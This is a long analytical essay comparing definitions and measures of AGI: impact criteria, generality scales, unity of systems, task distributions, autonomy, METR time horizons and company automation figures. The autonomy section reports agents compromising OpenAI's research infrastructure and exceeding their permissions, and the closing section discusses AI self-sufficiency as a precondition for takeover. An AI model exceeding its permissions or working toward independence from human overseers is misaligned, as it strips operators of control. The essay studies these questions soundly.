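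"Most significant driver" requires a ranking of causes, and the ranking depends on how one groups them, so the phrase is less exact than it seems beside "power". Suppose historians could assign 30% of the credit for a future boom to AI, 25% to cheap energy, and the rest to many smaller causes. AI would rank first. If they instead divided AI into language models (12%), robots (10%) and drug-design programs (8%), cheap energy would rank first, even though the boom was the same. Even under the first grouping, AI gets less than a third of the credit.

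Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the best answer to this. They argue that AI is unusual in being a common method behind a whole cluster of technologies, which is a reason to count the cluster as one cause. Karnofsky's phrase "widely credited" also helps, because a judge could rely on what historians and economists had written without needing a theory of causation. That would work where opinion was nearly unanimous, but not for a regime that used AI to keep itself in power, since some historians would credit AI and others the secret police.

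### When the change is a catastrophe

Growth figures would not capture human extinction, and they could fail to capture lesser catastrophes too. For example, growth might stay at 3% under a worldwide surveillance state. Davidson also points out that explosive growth would not necessarily be good for people or the planet.

One remedy is to measure other things as well. Muehlhauser's charts cover more than income, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top grade includes the reversal of trends that had seemed irreversible, so a permanent collapse of political freedom could count. Another is to add a separate clause for catastrophes, as the Future Fund did. Either remedy also makes it easier for narrow systems to qualify. Davidson argues that explosive growth requires AI that can do most jobs, because people would otherwise hold back production, but that is no reason to think that AI must be able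 to do most jobs before it can help to kill or silence people. A criterion that covers both outcomes would therefore be a good test of broad abilities if it were met by explosive growth, but hardly a test of them if it were met by a catastrophe.

### Whether impact can belong to a system at all

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole approach. They wrote the essay after OpenAI's o3 model led some commentators to declare that AGI had been achieved. The atomic bomb, they argue, was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its consequences were immediate, and they expect neither to be true of AGI.

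Their argument begins with the observation that people care about AGI because of its presumed effects. Those effects depend only loosely on what a system can do, and at least as much on whether firms reorganise their work, whether somebody builds useful products, and what the law allows. These changes took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. When a company releases a system, nobody yet knows whether it will transform anything. So a claim that the system is AGI, if meant as a claim about impact, can be judged only in retrospect, and nobody can act on it when the system is released.

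They apply this even to OpenAI's charter definition, under which AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In their view, this definition describes "the state of the world", so testing a system for it in a laboratory would be a category error. For example, society will not let AI run large experiments on human beings, so AI cannot do the whole of a medical researcher's job, however capable it becomes. They make the same point about a whole economy, writing that the Roman Empire would have had an industrial revolution if steam power alone were enough for one.

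Someone who defines AI by its impact can accept much of this objection. Cotra told Filan that she saw the lack of detail about the system as a benefit because it isolated what her organisation cared about, though she admitted that it made the idea less concrete. Narayanan and Kapoor are also interested in impact, and concede that a marked change in the rate of economic growth is a good proxy for whichever fundamental economic change one means. A forecaster who wants to know whether the economy will be growing at 10% in 2043 does not need that growth to be a property of any machine. The objection does apply if the forecaster announces the result as "AGI has been developed".

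Cotra's conditional test is a more direct answer, since it treats the power to transform as a disposition. A model could have the power to transform today's economy even if nobody deploys it, just as arsenic in a locked cupboard is poisonous even if nobody swallows it. But this power is harder to test than toxicity, because there is only one world economy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no simulation could reproduce the economy's complexity convincingly enough, so until AI has spread, nobody will know whether it could do the work even in principle. The test is also ambiguous about what "today's world" contains. If that includes today's laws and habits, very able AI might fail the test because hospitals and courts refuse to use it. If the test assumes that everyone is willing to use AI, it comes close to a test of ability.

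Part of the disagreement is about speed. If AI takes decades to spread, businesses and governments can learn little about what to do next from a company's announcement of AGI. Davidson describes a feedback loop that could bring change much sooner: AI produces ideas for better chips and software, which make it possible to run more AI, which produces more ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this loop would run quickly, because data collection and real-world experiments take time, but they acknowledge that they could be wrong and recommend watching for early signs of it. They add that a system could meet a definition of AGI and still be far from able to improve itself in this way, or the reverse. Toner, an AI policy researcher writing in 2026, concludes that anyone who expects AI to bring a sudden change should name the development they think will trigger it, such as the full automation of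 AI research, and explain why.

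## Generality: how broad, and whether one system or many

Nobody can measure a system's effect on the world economy before its release, but anyone with access to it can test how many things it can do. Researchers who want to recognise AGI before it transforms the economy therefore tend to look at generality, the breadth of tasks that a system can do or learn to do. Breadth, quality of performance and the ability to learn don't always occur together. A handyman may do many kinds of repairs, all of them badly, and a concert pianist may have no other skills. A bright ten-year-old can do few jobs, and none of them well, but could learn most of them.

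### Breadth crossed with performance

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates breadth and performance separately. Its grid has columns for narrow and general systems and six levels of performance, with examples from September 2023. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", is a co-author.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
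| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
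| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may do better on some. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT "Emerging" because it was weaker at mathematics and at getting facts right, even though it was competent at short essays and simple code. They think physical skills make a system more general but are not required for AGI.

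Morris and colleagues also use the grid to sort definitions. They place Agüera y Arcas's view that existing language models are already AGI at Emerging. They place Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. Two people could therefore agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

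"Competent" is a higher standard than it sounds, because that level and those above it compare a system with adults who already have the skill in question. A competent AGI would have to speak Finnish as well as the median Finnish speaker, draft wills as well as the median solicitor, and match the median skilled adult at most other cognitive tasks, a range of ability that no human comes close to.

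Morris and colleagues require systems in the general column to have "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. But they don't specify how long the learning must last. A language model can learn an invented card game from an explanation and play it for the rest of the conversation, but not retain it the next day. They seem to accept this kind of learning, since they put ChatGPT in the general column.

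"Levels of AGI" leaves open which tasks a system must be able to do, and what share of them. It says the share will probably be very high but less than 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Because nobody can list every task in advance, it proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. This is sensible for research but awkward for a bet, because one side might lose on a task nobody had thought of when the bet was made.

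In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the grid is a good start but needs more than two columns, because generality comes in degrees. They propose five levels of generality, plus a zero for systems that can do nothing in any domain.

| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G.1 | one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
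| G.2 | a group of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that call on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | none given |
| G.5 | every human cognitive task | none given |

This scale separates AlphaGo from a self-driving car, though both would count as narrow in the grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want such distinctions because a specialised system is unlikely to cause trouble in many sectors at once, while a general one may carry risks from one sector to another.

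The scale is least informative near the point where most people would start to talk about AGI. G.3 covers systems that can work in anywhere from a handful of domains to just under half of them. Where G.4 begins also depends on how one counts domains. If law, medicine and accountancy count as three domains, a system that has mastered them is further along than if they count as one domain called "professional knowledge". The parties to a bet would still have to choose a level, because they need a single answer.

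### Ten domains taken from intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. It tries to settle which tasks count by using a list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists built up this theory over decades by giving people many different tests and seeing which results rose and fell together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and each of these into narrower ones, and most major IQ tests now follow it.

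Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each a weight of 10%. A system's "AGI score" is the sum, and only 100% counts as AGI. They published these scores in October 2025:

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
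| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving what it knows, without inventing things | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026, the project's website still listed only these two models, and Hendrycks and colleagues had not added a score for any model released that year. The 57% is therefore the score of one model from 2025, and quoting it as the current distance to AGI would be a mistake.

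Both models' scores of zero for storing memories show that judgments of generality depend heavily on what one means by learning. This domain covers the ability to keep learning from recent experience, for example by remembering a user's corrections and applying them later without a reminder. Learning the card game and forgetting it overnight does not count here, although that kind of learning was enough for Morris and colleagues to call ChatGPT general.

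Hendrycks and colleagues test for abilities that well-educated people often have. They avoid combining the expertise of all such people into one superhuman standard, so an AI could score 100% without being able to draft a will. They accept this, and describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Their score does not directly predict which jobs machines will take over, so an AI could reach 100% without meeting any definition based on replacing human labour.

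The choice of equal weights has some odd consequences. Speed counts for as much as reasoning, and one of the ten abilities listed under speed is moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. A more basic worry is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. A person who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably has a good working memory in general, because working-memory skills tend to be correlated in people, but they may not be in a language model. Morris and colleagues similarly warn that researchers should check whether psychological tests are suitable for machines before relying on them.

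### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Adding up ten scores lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, since a system's weakest part often limits what the whole can do. Someone who cannot form new memories, for example, will struggle to learn a trade, however well they reason.

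Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages known as power means. Write the *n* domain scores as fractions *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ between 0 and 1. For an exponent *p*, the average is

- *M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*) when *p* is not 0
- *M*₀ = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*) when *p* is 0

The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 it gives the geometric mean, at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean, and as *p* goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's final measure is the average of *M*ₚ over *p* from −1 to 1.

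Consider one system that scores 50% in all ten domains and another that scores 100% in five and 0% in the other five. They have the same arithmetic mean, but the table shows how they separate as *p* falls. It also gives Fourati's results for GPT-4 and GPT-5. (He puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58%, a point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues.)

| Exponent | 50% in all ten | 100% in five, 0% in five | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
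| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p* = 1 (arithmetic) | 50% | 50% | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 16% | 50% |
| *p* = 0 (geometric) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over −1 to 1 | 50% | about 12% | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should strictly be 0, because it scored zero for storing memories and any product that includes a zero is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing every zero with a floor of one millionth, because zeros make the formula undefined for negative exponents. A floor of one thousandth would have given about 31%, and one trillionth about 4%. He describes the floor as a minimal detectable competence, but no memory test could distinguish a millionth from a trillionth.

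These averages also depend on how finely the tester divides abilities. When Fourati applied the geometric mean to the narrower abilities within each domain, GPT-5's score for reasoning fell from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights, and its score for hearing fell from 60% to almost nothing. He concludes that the original domain scores were inflated. But if the divisions are fine enough, almost anyone, including a well-educated adult with no ear for music, will score zero on something.

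Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. Fourati supports his measure by noting that these scores are closer to the 24% it gives GPT-5 than to 58%. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and harder puzzles would have lowered the ARC-AGI-2 scores without any change in the model.

The strict averages also give implausible scores to some people. A deaf mathematician with full marks in the other nine domains and none for hearing would have an arithmetic mean of 90%, but a geometric mean of 0, or 25% with Fourati's floor. Nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. A formula that treats all ten domains alike cannot distinguish weaknesses that impair everything else from those that can be worked around.

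The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under the 100% standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. No domain score can exceed 100%, so each average reaches 100% only when all ten domains do. The choice does affect how close a system looks before then, and it would matter for a bet with a lower threshold. At a threshold of 90%, a system with perfect scores in nine domains could pass with 0% in the tenth under the arithmetic mean, but would need at least 35% under the geometric mean and 47% under the harmonic mean.

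### One system or many

All these scores require a single system to test, whereas Beckstead's definition allows a different program to do each job. Morris and colleagues also seem willing to count many parts together, since one of their examples of something general is Mechanical Turk, which is many people behind one website.

By contrast, two 2020 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus each require a single "unified" system to pass several unrelated tests. They are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, by a user called Anthony, and *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system should be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on a test question or report its progress aloud during a practical task. The stated purpose is to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". Matuschak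 quotes this wording in his online notes but has a looser standard. He would call a model an AGI "of some kind" if it did about as well as a well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task, however it was built.

Two people argued online about what the Metaculus clause excludes. One thought that a single system able to pass such different tests without special training would have to be general enough to do many other things. The other replied that the clause does not rule out special training. A company could further train an existing language model on mathematics exams, word puzzles and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be one network, with no separate part for the game, that could talk about what it was doing. Yet it might be no better at anything else, and the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. The first person accepted the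 point but observed that nobody seemed to be training a model this way.

They were arguing about different kinds of unity. A system has unity of construction if it is one network rather than several joined together. It has unity of function if what it learns or works out in one task is available in another. The specially trained model has unity of construction but may have little unity of function.

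Suppose a program reads each request and passes it to one of a hundred specialist models. It lacks unity of construction, although a user typing into a single box might never notice. If the user asks it to explain its answer to a mathematics question, the mathematics model can do so. Requests that need more than one specialist are harder. A tenant might send the program a lease in French and ask for a letter disputing the rent. The legal model cannot read French, and the translation model can read the lease but cannot judge the legal position. A hundred specialists form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so the developer cannot build another specialist for every combination.

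The program could instead break the request into parts, have one model translate the lease, and pass the translation to the next. If it did this reliably for unforeseen requests, it would have considerable unity of function despite being assembled from separate models. The engineer Eric Drexler has similarly described advanced AI as a collection of specialised services. Existing products can also be hard to classify as one system or many. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which routes requests to either a faster model or a slower reasoning model.

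*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) sets conditions that could serve as tests for unity of function. One, compositionality, requires that a system that can do each of two tasks should usually be able to do them in combination, without an explosive increase in the time or computing power it needs. Another, transfer, requires that practice on some tasks improve performance on new ones. Majumdar includes transfer to exclude a "bag of independent skills". The router with a hundred fixed specialists would fail this condition, because nothing the legal model learns reaches the others.

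Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, which counts against requiring it to be built as one system. But the Metaculus clause is useful because the question includes only a few tests, and passing them should be evidence that a system can do other things as well. A single network that passes four unrelated tests without special preparation can probably pass a fifth, whereas four specialists that each pass one test provide no evidence about the fifth. Being built as one system is only a rough guide to generality, as the specially trained model shows. A criterion could test for generality more directly by forbidding special training or keeping some of the tests secret.

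### General over which tasks

Majumdar makes a more radical claim about all such definitions, which is that no system is general in itself. To call something AGI, he argues, one must specify a family of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. The likelihoods form what he calls a task distribution, written μ. For a finite list of tasks, a system's generality is its average score, weighted by μ:

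G = μ₁ × (score on task 1) + μ₂ × (score on task 2) + … + μₘ × (score on task *m*)

To prove that the distribution matters, he takes any system that does one task well and another badly, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The system passes if all the weight is on the task it does well and fails if all the weight is on the other. Nobody would call success on a single task generality, but the same thing can happen with broader distributions. Suppose a system scores 95% on office tasks and 20% on manual ones, and the pass mark is 80%. In an economy where office tasks make up nine-tenths of the distribution, the system averages 87.5% and counts as general, but in one where they make up half, it averages 57.5% and does not.

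Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the task distribution can destroy generality, but his theorem supports a weaker claim. He takes a system that must succeed on, for example, 95% of tasks, and moves slightly more than 5% of the total weight onto a task it cannot do. The system then fails, but this shift is larger than the failure rate the criterion allows. A system that fails on 1% of tasks would still pass after any shift of less than four percentage points, so fragility is mainly a problem for systems that barely pass.

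A definition can avoid choosing a distribution over tasks by requiring success under all of them. Majumdar shows that a system's lowest average score across all possible distributions is its score on its worst task, because one of those distributions puts all the weight on that task. Fourati's average gives the same result when *p* goes to minus infinity. A definition that requires success on "every" task on a list therefore depends on the list but not on weights, whereas one that requires success on "most" tasks depends on both.

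Defining AGI as the ability to learn anything does not help either. The "no free lunch" theorems show that if every conceivable pattern in the data is equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other. A method learns well in our world because it suits the patterns found here. The most ambitious mathematical account of a general agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, covers every environment that a computer could simulate, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that no computer could run it. AIXI also assumes a distribution over environments, giving more weight to those that a short program can describe.

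Majumdar thinks "human-level" intelligence is also a poor standard, and calls it a sociological comparison. He says that people differ enormously and are not general either. They handle conversation easily because they grew up with it, but they are very bad at large-scale arithmetic.

A fixed list of human tasks answers most of this, because it supplies the task distribution that Majumdar requires. The ten domains with equal weights are one such distribution, and a catalogue of occupational tasks weighted by hours worked is another. Neither is uniquely correct, and a system could pass one and fail the other, so anyone who announces that AGI has arrived should name the list they used. A bet only needs a list that both sides have accepted. Testing can still be useful even though Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI with complete accuracy. Similar theorems apply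 to most questions about how an arbitrary program will behave, and people still test software and rely on the results.

A list is worse at capturing what people can do outside it. If the tasks are public, developers can train for them, and a pass is then like the memorised Spanish exam. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by specifying kinds of task and letting testers write new questions. This brings back a version of Majumdar's problem, because a tester who wants the system to fail can keep adding tasks until it does. The parties could agree in advance how to draw new tasks, for example at random from an occupational catalogue on a fixed date, so that neither side chooses them.

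## Autonomy: what a system does without people

Several definitions of AGI require AI to work "unaided" or to be "autonomous". These words can refer to any of three properties, and a system can have one without the other two.

| Sense | What it means | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided execution | carrying out a task that somebody has set, without help along the way | Set the task, leave the system alone until it hands over the result, and grade the result |
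| Self-direction | forming and pursuing an aim that no person set | Trace the aim back and see whether a person asked for it, or for something it serves |
| Self-sufficiency | maintaining the AI systems and the hardware they run on | Ask whether they would still be running years after every human being had died |

A driverless taxi drives without help, but it is neither self-directed nor self-sufficient, because the passenger chooses the destination and mechanics maintain the car. A teenager who leaves school to start a band is self-directed but not self-sufficient, because her parents still buy the food. AI systems could be self-sufficient without being self-directed if they kept making chips for centuries, following the final instruction of their last human manager.

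Self-direction is the hardest of these to test, because most tasks involve choosing smaller aims along the way. If a shopkeeper tells a program to raise sales and it decides to redesign the website, the program chose the redesign, but the shopkeeper set the overall aim. If it spends the shop's revenue on something unrelated to sales, no person set that aim. A vague instruction such as "do something useful" falls somewhere in between. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI agents, makes a similar distinction. It treats autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and separately lists "goal-directed behavior", the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. This second category still combines forming objectives with achieving them, although a chess program can achieve an objective that it could never have formed.

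### What the definitions mean

"Unaided" usually means that a machine carries out tasks without help. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, machines must accomplish the tasks that workers do, no matter who chose the tasks. Karnofsky's condition on jobs is similar. His condition on science requires somewhat more, because the AI must be able to do everything human scientists do, which includes choosing many of their own questions. This is still less than full self-direction, since a government could set the aim of cheap fusion power and leave the AI to choose the experiments.

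OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" and compares them with people at economically valuable work. Most employees do work that somebody else has set, so "autonomous" again most naturally means able to carry out a task without help. People who argue about the definition seem to read it this way. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met it. Cotra (2026) replied in *Self-sufficient AI* that the model could not yet do some useful work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Their disagreement did not depend on whether the model had aims of its own.

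The Future Fund's organisers, replying to the reader who raised the virus case, described AI acting "without human direction". Directing someone can mean choosing their task or steering them through it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, describes a system that carries out well-defined tasks "under human direction", which suggests that people at least choose the tasks. In the virus case, a person chose to kill, so the organisers' phrase most naturally refers to self-direction, meaning who set the aim.

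### Autonomy without generality, and the reverse

A trading program that buys and sells shares all day with nobody approving its orders is autonomous, but it is narrow if it can do nothing else. A language model that can discuss tax law, cookery and physics is general, but it is not autonomous if it does nothing until somebody types a question and stops when it has answered.

The language model answers each question unaided, but almost any system can do some small task without help. The model lacks autonomy over larger projects, because a person has to divide them into questions and act on the answers. The degree of unaided execution therefore depends on how large and difficult a task a person can hand over. The trading program's autonomy is also limited, since its owner chose the aim of making money.

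Autonomy and generality are most clearly independent for simple tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest that AI may need certain general abilities, such as knowing when to ask a person for help, before people would want it to work with little supervision. Self-sufficiency requires much more breadth. AI systems that survived without people would have to mine, build and repair, so they would have to be general as a group, even if each system were narrow.

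### Ability and permission

A system that can work alone may still work with people, as Karnofsky allowed in his condition on science. That condition concerns ability, so the presence of physicists in the laboratory would not by itself show that the AI had failed it.

Some evidence suggests that people let AI do less alone than it could. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces a summary of Anthropic's findings about its programming agent, Claude Code. In the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose over three months from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that improvements in ability don't fully explain the increase and that existing models could work more autonomously than they do.

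People may also let a system work alone even though it does the job badly. For example, a firm can let a bad program answer customers' complaints with nobody checking the replies. How people use a system is therefore poor evidence of what it can do unaided.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from their levels of AGI. Their six autonomy levels describe how people and AI divide the work. For each one, they estimate which performance level on their AGI scale would probably make that division workable.

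| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | AI that would probably make it workable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | people do everything | sketching with a pencil | none |
| 1: Tool | a person controls the task and automates the dull parts | revising a text with a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | having a language model summarise documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
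| 3: Collaborator | people and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | training at chess with a program that also analyses the games | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, while people guide it or do parts of the work | using AI to advance science | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | personal assistants that act alone (none in 2023) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

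In their terms, greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but designers and users decide which level to adopt, partly on the basis of safety. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners and people taking a driving test will need cars they control themselves. Some people will drive for pleasure, and others will have to when the sensors fail in bad weather. Similarly, the owners of an AGI might let it run a warehouse alone but require a doctor's approval for every prescription. If autonomy were part of the definition, the same system would count as an AGI in the warehouse but not when it needed a doctor's approval.

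This is a good argument against defining AGI by the autonomy people grant a system. It doesn't apply to a definition that requires the ability to work unaided, since the system has that ability in both places. The scale also combines different senses of autonomy. Level 1 concerns who does the work, but at level 3 people and AI also coordinate goals, which is a step towards self-direction. At level 5, Morris and colleagues assume that the AI can act in an "aligned fashion" without constant oversight and will consult people when necessary. A system that ignored its owners and pursued its own aims would fit level 5 badly, although most people would call it autonomous.

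People also do not always get the level of autonomy they choose for a system. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. The restrictions reduced what the agents were allowed to do but not their abilities, and the agents had already shown that they could exceed their permissions.

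### Measuring unaided work by the length of the task

One way to test autonomy is to find how long a task can get before an AI fails to complete it unaided. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced such a measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience, on average, to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. It then gives an agent each task six times and lets it work until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or computation. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results to predict the agent's chance of success from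 the time a person would take. If the curve falls to 80% for half-hour tasks and 50% for two-hour tasks, the agent's 80% horizon is half an hour and its 50% horizon is two hours.

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR's result for this model was "at least" 16 hours.

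METR has few tasks that long. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. A tester needs many tasks that a model often fails to find the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and the collection has fewer and fewer of these for the best models. The human times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) said that errors in these times probably inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. One correction would reduce those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A measured horizon of 16 hours could therefore be about 11 hours, or as little as six and a half.

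A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do. METR says explicitly that it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, so Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours can be misread. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon might need only a few hours for a task that takes a person 16. Conversely, a simple program can run alone for a month copying files without doing anything difficult.

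A long horizon on these tasks would not establish that AI could do most jobs unaided. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite standards of success. METR likens the human times to those of a new employee who doesn't know the project, since an experienced colleague would often be faster. Even on the test's own tasks, a 50% horizon doesn't guarantee success on any particular one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

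Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter when AI must operate a computer by looking at the screen, and gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Newer models have since replaced that one, but the comparison still shows why a single number for "autonomy" would mislead. METR's tests also don't measure self-direction, because METR sets every task.

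### How much research AI companies hand over

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measurements of the share of their own research that AI does. These measurements come from real work, an advantage over METR's tasks, but the companies measured themselves and have a commercial interest in the results.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. To measure its agents' performance, it used an AI classifier to sort researchers' sessions by outcome and by how long the work would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

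Suppose agents succeed at 80 out of 100 tasks, and people intervene in 45 of those 80. A strict test of unaided execution would count only the other 35 as successes. That may be too harsh, since some interventions could have been unnecessary, or a researcher could have changed her mind. OpenAI's figure does not separate these cases from those in which the agent was stuck. The classifier could also have misjudged some sessions, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and presumably prefer ones they expect to go well.

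OpenAI's agents showed much less sign of self-direction. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 working days of labour for every working day by people in its research organisation, yet high-level planning made up only a "minimal fraction" of their output. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. That would require a different kind of autonomy from the intern's, although OpenAI says it wants the researcher to work under human supervision.

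Anthropic measures its progress with a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated the automation of each from 0 to 5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that at level 3 AI "collaborates", which means it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, where AI works with no human involvement.

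"Leads" overstates the AI's role here, since a person still makes the request and supervises, and the AI may leave part of the task undone. The step from level 4 to level 5 is also larger than the numbering suggests. Level 4 requires the AI to carry out a task unaided. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a level 5 system would also identify the problem itself, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. A company could therefore reach 100% at level 4 with people still choosing every problem.

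Anthropic based its index on internal records, including messages between staff, which may be better than asking employees for their impressions. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey whose questions were too coarse. But records also need interpretation, and somebody has to decide whether a person who approved a plan in two words was supervising or collaborating. Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor its key measurements. Until outsiders have checked them, the rise from under 1% to 26% is better evidence of a rapid change than of the exact share, and the two companies' figures cannot be compared directly.

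### Forecasting self-sufficient AI

Cotra avoids the term AGI because she thinks it "practically begs to be watered down". In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she proposed forecasting self-sufficient AI instead. She defines this as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, robots, power stations and factories that support it, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She notes that Vitalik Buterin suggested something similar as a definition of AGI in 2025.

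To meet this standard, AI would have to do far more than run existing machines. At first it might make more copies of itself by writing more efficient software, but eventually it would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings to hold them. As materials ran short or the climate changed, the AI would have to invent new technology.

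Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. If AI systems killed everyone while they still needed people to maintain the power grid, they would soon stop working. Systems that planned to survive human extinction would have to become self-sufficient first. AGI has no such direct connection with takeover, since a system could do most office work and still depend on thousands of electricians.

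Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If robots could maintain every power station but people still did the work, AI might not survive without those people, and the milestone would not have been reached. She regards this as an advantage. She expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. Someone who thinks new technology spreads slowly would expect a much longer gap between the ability and the milestone.

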